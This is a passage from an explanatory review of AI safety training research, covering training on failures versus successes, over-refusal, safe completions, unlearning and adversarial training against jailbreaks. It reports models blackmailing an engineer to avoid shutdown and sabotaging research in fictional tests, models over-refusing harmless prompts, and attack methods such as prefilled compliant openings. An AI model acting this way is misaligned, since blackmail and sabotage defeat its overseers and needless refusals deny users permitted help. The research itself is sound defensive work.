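1. The old model answers each question several times, a checker labels the answers, and the method estimates r.
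2. On right answers, ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the new model's probability.
3. On wrong answers, fine-tuning raises the implied probability instead, which requires lowering the new model's probability.
4. The new model becomes the old model for the next round.

Suppose r is 25% and the old model gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time. The new model starts out identical to the old one, so the implied probability is also 10%. If the new model's probability falls to 4%, the implied probability rises to (0.10 − 0.25 × 0.04)/0.75 = 12%. It reaches its maximum of 13.3% when the new model never gives that answer.

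The researchers prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on wrong answers alone reaches the same target as training on right answers alone. The proof still needs r, which comes from counting the right answers. The target is the old model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion, so in the first token example, the two right steps would end at 75% and 25%. Scaling leaves a zero probability at zero, so the target can't include right answers that the old model could never produce.

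NFT makes the same update as GRPO when the current model wrote all the sampled answers and the questions are suitably weighted. The updates differ once the model has changed from the version that wrote the answers. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on right answers | 48.3 | 52.8 |
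| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Right answers alone produced about 80% of NFT's gain in both models, but wrong answers can be worth more than the remaining 20%. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen on MATH500, right answers alone and wrong answers alone each produced more than 90% of the full gain, so much of what the model learns from the two must overlap. The strength of the penalty also matters, because overall performance fell when NFT penalised wrong answers too aggressively as they became more likely.

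### What may carry over to safety

These experiments suggest that training only on failures can be enough to select among behaviours a model already has, but not to teach it a new one. Applying this to safety training is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments trained a model to refuse harmful requests or resist attacks, and nearly all used mathematics or logic problems with a definite right answer.

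The token examples might apply to safety training, with safe responses to a harmful request as the right steps and ways of complying with it as the wrong steps. A model that already responds safely 40% of the time could improve a great deal from suppressing its failures. If a model responds safely only 1% of the time, suppressing one kind of harmful answer would mostly lead to another kind. The developer would then need to supply a safe answer, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues did for the attacks their model never resisted.

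A model that already has the right behaviour may lose it in training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) discusses earlier work in which preference training made responses with the opposite meaning from the preferred one more likely, when the preferred and rejected responses had similar internal representations. It also cites an experiment that rewarded a model for correct true-or-false verdicts in order to train it not to flatter users. Afterwards, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%. The equivalent error in safety training would be refusing harmless requests, which a checker that looks only for harmful answers would never detect.

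The benefit of variety may not carry over to safety training either. In mathematics, one right answer in 256 attempts counts as a success, which is why wrong-only training scores so well on that measure. But an attacker who can retry needs only one unsafe answer. A model that responds safely 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, has about a 92% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer in 256 attempts. The narrower behaviour that right-only training produces could therefore be an advantage, provided that the responses it reinforces are safe.

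## Fine-tuning on collected failures and on good conduct

A model can respond safely to a harmful request in many ways. It can refuse in one sentence, explain the danger or help with a harmless part of the task. Developers who fine-tune a model on failures from red-teaming therefore also have to decide what, if anything, the model should learn to do instead.

### Red-team data that showed only what to avoid

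*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained an early chat assistant. Workers chatted with the model, which offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The conversation then continued from the chosen response. The first round of collection produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for red-teaming.

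Every red-teaming comparison also included a less harmful response, which the reward model learned to prefer. But because workers kept choosing the worse response, the conversations tended to become more harmful. From the second turn on, even the better response could be poor, because the conversation had usually gone wrong already. According to Bai and colleagues, the models therefore never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like after the first turn.

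Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model can probably score very well on harmlessness just by recognising harmful requests and saying that it can't answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful.

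The scores fit this explanation. On red-teaming prompts, the trained model scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On helpfulness prompts, its scores were well within the usual range, so it still had room to improve.

The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also recommended that other developers ask workers to choose the best response to a harmful request. A model could then learn to explain why the request was harmful, or even to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". But in early trials, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful response. Bai and colleagues did not compare models trained on the two kinds of data, so they did not measure how much of the evasiveness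 came from how they collected the data.

### Over-refusal as a missing success

Over-refusal can have a similar cause. If every alarming-sounding prompt in the training data ends in a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing anything that sounds alarming. Nothing in the data shows that it should answer "How to kill a Python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. Examples of answering cooking questions do little to correct this, because those questions don't sound alarming.

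Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The compliance rate is the share of these prompts that the model answers. A model that never refuses has a perfect compliance rate, so researchers also need to report how often it responds safely to harmful prompts.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal by the similarity between prompts. When a model learns to refuse prompt x, the probability that it refuses another prompt, x′, changes roughly in proportion to

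K(x′, x) = the similarity between the parameter changes that would affect its outputs on the two prompts

The researchers calculated K for the first token of the response, because that token largely determines whether the model refuses. K between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes stayed high throughout fine-tuning, so refusals spread from the harmful prompts to the look-alikes. Even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% early and midway through training, although the data contained 20 ordinary examples for every refusal.

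They compared three ways to train a model:

- **Plain safety tuning** used 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals.
- **Added look-alikes** used the same data plus harmless look-alikes from XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal.
- **Contrastive training** added a stage before plain safety tuning. In this stage, the model learned to represent 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts differently in its middle layers.

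The compliance rates below are averages over four sets of look-alikes that the researchers did not use in training. The safety rates cover 938 harmful prompts.

| Model and measure | Plain safety tuning | Added look-alikes | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, compliance | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compliance | 72% | 78% | 88% |
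| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, compliance | 82% | 82% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Adding harmless look-alikes raised average compliance in only one of the three models. Even on XSTest, the source of the added examples, the models answered only 74–84% of the harmless prompts. But XSTest has just 250 of these look-alikes, about 1% of the training data, so a larger set might have worked better.

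Contrastive training raised compliance by 10 to 16 percentage points with little or no loss of safety. It mainly taught the models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than how to answer them. Information about success can therefore be useful even when it is only a label marking a prompt as harmless.

Contrastive training lowered Llama's accuracy by five or six percentage points on two of the five knowledge tests. For the two larger models, an AI judge preferred its responses to those from plain safety tuning in only 46% of comparisons. The compliance rates are approximate because Lu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A useless answer without any of these phrases would count as compliance.

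### From refusals to safe completions

Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor entirely safe to answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned either to comply or to refuse. Asked for the technical details of igniting a firework material from a distance, o3 gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different wording made the same request sound more suspicious. The model based its decision on the apparent intent of the prompt instead of the danger of the answer.

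OpenAI therefore introduced safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each response to a safety-related prompt earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A serious violation of the safety policy scores 0 for safety, and a minor one scores between 0 and 1. A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

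The scores in this example are invented, for a request that the model can safely answer only in general terms.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| General overview without dangerous details | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the reward depended only on whether the model correctly refused, both refusals would score the same and training would not favor the better one. The new reward ranks the safe responses, which provides the information that Anthropic's early red-team data lacked.

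To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. They sampled four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with safe-completion training was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones, except for malicious requests for help with illegal activity, where it was slightly less safe. The researchers argue that these additional failures were probably less severe.

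Among safe responses to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a response with safety advice at least one point more, and training rewarded responses in much the same way.

In a more independent check, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

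The failures that remained also tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled comparison showed a shift in the same direction.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in safety research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. In this approach, training on successes can teach the model which of several safe responses is best, as well as prevent over-refusal.

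### The case for failures alone

Good responses are expensive, however, and some researchers have tried to do without them. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) argue that red-teamers and users can supply harmful examples cheaply, while developers often have to pay people to write helpful ones. Because one harmful answer can outweigh many good ones, they argue, a developer with few resources should first stop the harmful answers, even if the model produces nonsense in their place.

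Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. The method used here is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary fine-tuning by lowering the probability of each harmful answer. The loss has up to three parts:

1. The first lowers the probability of known harmful answers.
2. The second, which is optional, trains the model to give random, unrelated answers to the same prompts.
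3. The third keeps the model's predictions on ordinary questions close to those of the original model.

The third part is a benign anchor, so even this early method did not train only on failures. But it had no examples of good responses to harmful prompts.

Yao and colleagues compared the method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. The table shows results on 200 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output, so a very low value means the text is highly repetitive.

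| Training | Harmful responses | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.80 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 0.81 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent with the anchor | 3% | 0.10 |
| The same, plus random answers | 7% | 0.82 |
| The same, plus a fixed refusal instead | 3% | 0.82 |

Gradient ascent produced only nine fewer harmful responses than RLHF, but it took about 2% of the computing time. Both methods made the model far safer than the original. These results support the claim that training on failures, combined with an anchor, can be enough if the aim is just to stop harmful output.

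However, the model's output on harmful prompts was mostly blank space or nonsense. Training it to reply to every harmful prompt in the data with the same sentence, "I can't assist it", was enough to make the output readable without increasing harmful responses (last row of the table). This could not teach the model to explain its refusals or offer an alternative.

Yao and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal. They took their ordinary questions from a test of factual knowledge, not from a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The model might have learned to produce nonsense whenever a question looked alarming. They did find a similar shortcut when the harmful and ordinary examples had different formats, such as questions and book passages, because the model could use the format alone to decide how to respond.

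### Why later methods preserve ordinary behaviour

Yao and colleagues included an anchor because gradient ascent alone ruined the model. After about 200 batches, the loss on harmful answers was extremely high, but the model still gave other harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it no longer gave harmful answers, but it also responded to ordinary questions with nonsense. They generally found it harder to preserve ordinary behaviour than to remove harmful behaviour. Further training on normal text did not preserve ordinary behaviour well. Matching the original model's probabilities for every possible next token worked best.

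*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why gradient ascent causes this collapse. The method minimises the logarithm of a bad response's probability, which has no lower limit. The push on the response's score does not weaken as the probability approaches zero. Training on a fixed set of failures therefore keeps correcting mistakes that the model no longer makes, which is the overcorrection described earlier.

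Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO without the preferred responses. The loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is the response's current probability divided by its probability before training, and β controls how quickly training loses interest in a response that has become unlikely. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by

2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

At the start, ρ and this weight are both 1. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.18 once the response has become ten billion times less likely, whereas with gradient ascent it would still be 1. The probability of a long response can drop that far because it is the product of many token probabilities.

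Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. They also tested it on a model that had learned the biographies of 200 fictional authors and then had to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to forget 10% of the data without damaging the model. NPO gave reasonable results even at 50%, but the best versions also trained on the biographies that the model was supposed to remember. A better loss for failures therefore did not remove the need to train on what the model should keep. The test also concerned facts, so it is only weak evidence about how a model would respond to harmful requests.

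In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) rely on failures for a different reason. They argue that people's labels for good responses are unreliable. In the safety datasets they examined, the preferred responses were often only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. Training on such pairs can reinforce harmful behaviour. Their method therefore uses only the responses that people rejected, and compares each one with 11 responses the model generates itself. Instructing the model to behave ethically helps make these responses better than the rejected one.

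The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a model that could follow instructions but had little safety training, on about 14,000 prompts. A reward model scored how harmful its responses were, with lower scores meaning safer responses. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original on harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Training | Harmfulness | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | – |
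| Gradient ascent on rejected responses | 1.21 | 20% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | −0.35 | 35% |
| DPO on preferred and rejected responses | −1.02 | 32% |
| Duan and colleagues' method | −4.27 | 62% |
| The same, without the model's own responses | −0.91 | 34% |
| The same, without the ethical instructions | 1.09 | 22% |

The rejected responses were valuable, but the method also needed good responses to compare them with. Without the ethical instructions, it was barely better than no training, and worse than using no model-generated responses at all. The model's ordinary responses were often harmful, so the method probably reinforced the behaviour it was supposed to remove. "Negative-only" therefore describes the human labels but not everything the model learns from.

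Gradient ascent did much worse here than in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, possibly because the training was too light. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, and Yao and colleagues had to keep training long after the loss had become very high.

Duan and colleagues also tested the effect of adding high-quality positive responses to Phi-3-mini's training. The model wrote these responses by correcting itself, and GPT-4o checked them. Harmfulness fell only slightly, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. When training already included many failures and reasonable responses to compare them with, adding better responses mainly made the model more helpful.

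### Good conduct with and without reasons

Examples of good behaviour can also differ greatly in how much they teach. In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal through harmful actions, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude from doing this.

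The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training. Almost all of that training had used ordinary chats, while in the tests the model had to act through software tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to rely on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

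Most of the experiments fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took a harmful action in three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Before this fine-tuning, it did so 22% of the time on average.

The first dataset contained about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests. Claude wrote the responses, and an AI judge kept only those in which Claude did not take the harmful action. Training on these examples reduced the rate of harmful actions only to 15%. The researchers then generated responses with added instructions, such as to act transparently and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethical problem openly, and training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

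Another dataset, called "difficult advice", was much less like the tests. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked Claude for advice, so Claude did not have to act in the situation. The responses followed Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

| Training data | Amount of text | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
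| Good behaviour in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The final rate was probably about 1%, although the introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives it as zero. Kutasov and colleagues later report that one step in preparing the advice data reduced the rate from 19% by a factor of 19.

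All four datasets in the table consist of good responses, so the experiment compares different kinds of good responses and different ranges of situations. It does not compare learning from successes with learning from failures, because no version of the model trained on harmful responses as examples of what to avoid.

It also doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The added instructions also asked Claude to be transparent, follow rules and leave final decisions to people, so they may have changed the values in the responses as well as the explanations. The researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so the explanations were part of the visible response.

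A final revision made the advice data much more effective. Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to follow that part more closely. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%. The unrevised responses also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution and covered equally varied situations, so those two features were not enough without better responses.

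The advice data also seemed to generalise better. The model trained on it had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training on test-like scenarios improved the test results but did not reduce misaligned behaviour on this assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

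Examples of good conduct can help even when their format differs from the task's. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

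Failures were still important in this work. The researchers found the gap through the blackmail tests and used the same tests to judge each remedy. They also added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to some of the existing reinforcement-learning exercises, which used harmful requests and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The user's request stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but its results on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster.

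## Adversarial training and the model's own safe behaviour

Fine-tuning on collected failures corrects weaknesses that red-teamers have already found. Adversarial training searches for new ones after each round of training, so it keeps up with the model's failures better than a fixed dataset can. But most versions also use the model's good behaviour, either to preserve its answers to ordinary questions or to show it how to respond under attack.

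### The training loop

Adversarial training has an inner search and an outer update. The search looks for the version of a harmful request that is most likely to make the model comply, and the update makes compliance less likely. The aim is to minimise

average over harmful requests of [highest probability of a harmful response to any altered version of the request]

Researchers call this a min-max problem. No search can check every possible version, so in practice the loop is approximate:

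1. Take a harmful request that the model normally refuses.
2. Search for a change to the request that makes the model comply.
3. Fine-tune the model to give a prescribed refusal to the changed request.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

Searching over text is slow because it requires trying many versions of each request. Many recent methods, such as latent adversarial training (LAT), instead alter the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which takes far less computation.

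Research on image classifiers had already separated good and bad behaviour in the loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, whose loss has one term for accuracy on unaltered images and another for resistance to altered ones. According to *A3T* (2022), a later method, MART, was the first to explicitly treat misclassified and correctly classified examples differently. One term in MART's loss gives less weight to images the classifier already gets right.

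### Benign anchors

Refusing everything would minimise a loss computed only on attacks, so developers add a benign anchor:

total loss = loss on attacks + λ × loss on ordinary prompts

The second term is usually either an ordinary-data loss, which trains the model to reproduce fixed answers to harmless prompts, or the KL penalty described earlier, with the original model as the reference. The KL penalty is zero until the model changes, so it only resists change, whereas an ordinary-data loss also pulls the model towards the style of the fixed answers.

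The weight λ sets how much the anchor counts. A higher λ usually makes the model answer more of the harmless prompts but leaves it easier to attack.

### The trade-off between robustness and compliance

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They argue that most adversarial training covers too few kinds of prompt, so a model that resists an elaborate attack may still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts from a harmful response and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text, to write prompts that would naturally lead to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best against the model. Training then alters the model's internal representation of these prompts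 to make them even more effective. A KL penalty on ordinary conversations anchors the model to its original behaviour.

To trace the trade-off, they trained Llama-3-8B with different anchor weights and different numbers of search steps, then plotted two measures:

- **Robustness** is the share of 100 new harmful requests for which none of about 1,000 diffusion-written prompts succeeded.
- **Compliance** is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

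DAT was more robust than the earlier methods at every level of compliance compared. When tuned to comply almost as often as the original model, it was still about as robust as earlier adversarial training. The table shows the main trained versions.

| Llama-3-8B | Compliance | Broken by diffusion-written prompts | Broken by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 46% | 88% | 88% |
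| MixAT, which combines two kinds of attack | 46% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 46% | 32% | 36% |

The curve gives DAT an advantage because DAT trains on diffusion-written prompts, although for different harmful behaviours. DAT also leads in the last column, which is a fairer comparison.

The improvement came mainly from training on better attacks. DAT and continuous adversarial training used the same kind of anchor, and DAT complied no more often, but it trained on a much wider range of successful attacks. In another test, Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, which did not work even against an undefended model. At equal compliance, the first model resisted 78% of the test requests and the second 39%. The model therefore learned much less about resisting attacks from prompts it already handled safely.

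However, all three adversarially trained models in the table answered about 20 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than the original. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, found a similar drop on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Their own method, which includes a KL anchor, searches for many internal changes at once so that the model fails in varied ways, such as by role-playing or writing code.

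| Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| LAT | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| DAT | 15.4% | 27.4% | 3.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

Every method at least doubled the refusal rate, except that Chen and colleagues' own fell just short for Llama. They also tried fine-tuning on refusals without any attacks. The resulting model fitted the training data fastest but remained much easier to attack, which again suggests the failures were necessary.

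### Adversarial Self-Distillation

A prescribed refusal gives the model one example of good behaviour, but the model often has better examples of its own. It already refuses most harmful requests when they arrive without an attack. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, use this behaviour as the training signal. The model answering the plain request is the teacher, and the same model under attack is the student. Each round works as follows:

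1. Attack the current model and collect the prompts that succeed. Leave out requests that the teacher would answer harmfully even without an attack.
2. Have the student respond to an attacked prompt.
3. If a judge rates the response as harmful, give the teacher the plain request and the student's response so far. At each token, record which next tokens the teacher considers likely.
4. Move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at all of those points.
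5. Have the student also answer ordinary prompts, and keep its probabilities there close to the teacher's. This is the benign anchor.

After a number of updates, the student becomes the next teacher and the attacks start again.

The loss at each token is a KL divergence,

sum over next tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. Because each term is multiplied by p, the loss is largest where the student strongly favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose the student has begun to comply and would continue with instructions 90% of the time, while the teacher would do so 20% of the time and otherwise turn back. The update then makes turning back more likely, in whatever words the teacher would use.

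Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) still focuses on failures, since a response in which the student resists the attack adds nothing to the attack term. But it pairs each failure with the model's own safe behaviour as a target, so the training signal includes what to do instead.

### Why a fixed refusal can leave recovery undetermined

A model that has started to comply can still recover by stopping and refusing. Attackers can test this by writing the first few words of a compliant answer and having the model continue. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove two propositions about what ordinary adversarial training determines in this situation.

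The first concerns training on a fixed refusal, which evaluates the model only at points along that refusal, such as after "I'm sorry, but", and never after "Sure, here is". Two models can therefore have the same training loss even if one always recovers from that second opening and the other never does. They would also look almost identical in ordinary tests, because their overall refusal rates can differ by no more than the probability of reaching that opening.

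The second concerns methods that also penalise a harmful example, as DAT does. After "Sure, here is", training might lower the probability of the example's next word, "how". That probability could shift to a word that begins a refusal or to one that continues the harmful answer, such as "the". The training loss is the same either way. This is a version of the earlier problem that suppressing one mistake can make another more likely.

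Both propositions assume that a model can set its probabilities at each point independently. A real network uses the same parameters at every point, so training on refusals may also improve recovery. The propositions therefore show which behaviours the training objective does not constrain, but not how a trained model will behave.

A further result explains why matching the teacher should help. If K is the total KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations from some point, their chances of recovering from that point differ by at most √(K/2). When K is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. When K is 2 or more, the limit is at least 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. The limit is also useful only if the teacher would recover, and the loss used in practice only approximates K.

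### Results for Adversarial Self-Distillation

Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for five rounds and Llama-3-8B for seven, then tested them on 100 new harmful requests. A request counts as broken if any attempt with any of five kinds of attack succeeded. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Requests broken | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
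| Qwen, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen, ASD | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen, DAT then ASD | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama, DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| Llama, ASD | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

ASD was much harder to attack than DAT on both models. On Qwen, the size of its advantage depends heavily on one attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. This attack succeeded on 35% of requests against DAT in these tests but on none in the tests by Hu and colleagues, who reported an overall success rate of 18% against DAT on Qwen. The advantage on Llama is better supported, since they reported 36% against DAT on that model. Each result comes from a single training run.

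The evidence is mixed on whether models can recover after starting to comply. The researchers forced each model to begin with the first words of a compliant answer and let it continue. On Qwen, with eight forced tokens, the DAT model no longer refused directly, while the ASD model still refused in a substantial share of cases. The DAT model also rarely gave harmful answers, but it often stopped early or repeated the same word. On Llama, both models complied 9% of the time after eight forced tokens, and the DAT model refused explicitly more often than the ASD model (16% versus 6%).

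The two methods also differ in how much their refusals vary. When the researchers sampled 100,000 responses from Qwen to plain harmful requests, the model trained with DAT gave the same response 99.7% of the time, while almost all of the ASD-trained model's responses were different. Learning from the teacher's full range of responses seems to have preserved variety that training on one fixed refusal removed.

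Both methods made the model less willing to answer harmless prompts that sound harmful. ASD reduced compliance on Qwen from 84% to 31%, and DAT reduced it to 50%. The ASD-trained model refused 68% of harmless prompts that used a word with a second, violent meaning, compared with 8% for the original model. In one case it called stopping a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands anyway. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed nearly all of this damage.

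### The model's own responses and fixed answers

ASD differs from DAT in its attacks, its loss and its anchor, so comparing them can't show how much the teacher contributed. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that are more alike. Both use a teacher that receives the plain request and a student that receives the attacked version. In one, the student imitates answers the teacher wrote in advance. In the other, the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores each token, as in ASD.

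Training on fixed answers and training on the model's own responses both stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on 12% and 4% of new harmful requests against two Qwen models trained on fixed answers, compared with 0% and 1% against those trained on their own responses. Across all three models, the average success rate against fixed-answer training was about 5%, although the paper's abstract implies 13%.

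On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the methods produced about equal robustness, but training on the fixed answers damaged the model far more. Its accuracy fell below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, and it refused many more harmless requests. Training on the model's own responses preserved much more of its ability. Both methods had access to the teacher's safe behaviour, so how a method uses good behaviour can matter as much as whether it uses any.

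The source of the fixed answers matters too. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeatedly found an internal feature that a model relied on to refuse, blocked it along with those found earlier, and trained the model to refuse without them. They trained on refusals and ordinary answers written by the original model. When they instead used existing answers from other sources, attacks succeeded almost twice as often and compliance fell.

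### Training on character statements

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial training without any harmful requests. The training data are 66 statements about character, mostly based on a standard set of personality traits. The model learns to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which describe traits such as malice or flattery. During training, an adversarial search alters the model's internal state to make it give the wrong response, and the model learns to give the right one anyway.

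On Llama-3-8B, six kinds of attack succeeded 12–27% of the time against the original model and 0–6% after this training. LAT did about as well with more than 150,000 examples, but it reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 75% to 46%, while training on the character statements reduced it only to 74%. When the researchers reversed the right responses, so that the model learned to agree with the bad traits, most attacks succeeded more often than against the original model. The content of the statements therefore mattered as well as the training procedure. The method helped Llama-2-7B much less, reducing the strongest attack's success rate only from 40% to 34%.

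These results suggest that a model can become safer without training on harmful requests, at least if it has already learned to refuse them. Both Llama models had been through safety training, so the character statements may have strengthened existing behaviour instead of teaching new behaviour.

Le and colleagues also claim that their method better balances safety and helpfulness. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, LAT refused 99.6% of the harmless prompts and their method refused 97.3%, so out of 1,000 such prompts LAT would answer 4 and their method 27. That is a real difference, but neither model usefully separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

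They give no figure for the original model, which may already have refused most of these prompts, so it is also unclear how much of this over-refusal came from training. Chen and colleagues found an over-refusal rate of only 38% for LAT on Llama-3-8B, but they trained their own version and did not report using the hard subset. The character-trained model did as well as the original on ordinary harmless requests, which is consistent with it refusing mainly when a request sounds alarming.

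### Removing only the benign anchor

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested what the anchor contributes by removing it and keeping everything else the same for one round of training on Llama-3-8B. They did this with both ASD and ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's fixed answers, using the same initial attacks.

| Training | Requests broken | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
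| ASD with anchor | 98% | 75.6% | 63.9% |
| ASD without anchor | 1% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Fixed answers with anchor | 51% | 40.4% | 63.9% |
| Fixed answers without anchor | 4% | 1.2% | 63.5% |

Without the anchor, both methods produced a model that refused almost every harmless prompt in the test. The models kept their knowledge, since their MMLU scores barely changed, but they could no longer tell when an answer was appropriate. The anchor used ordinary conversations rather than harmless prompts that sound harmful, so even plain examples of normal behaviour can limit over-refusal.

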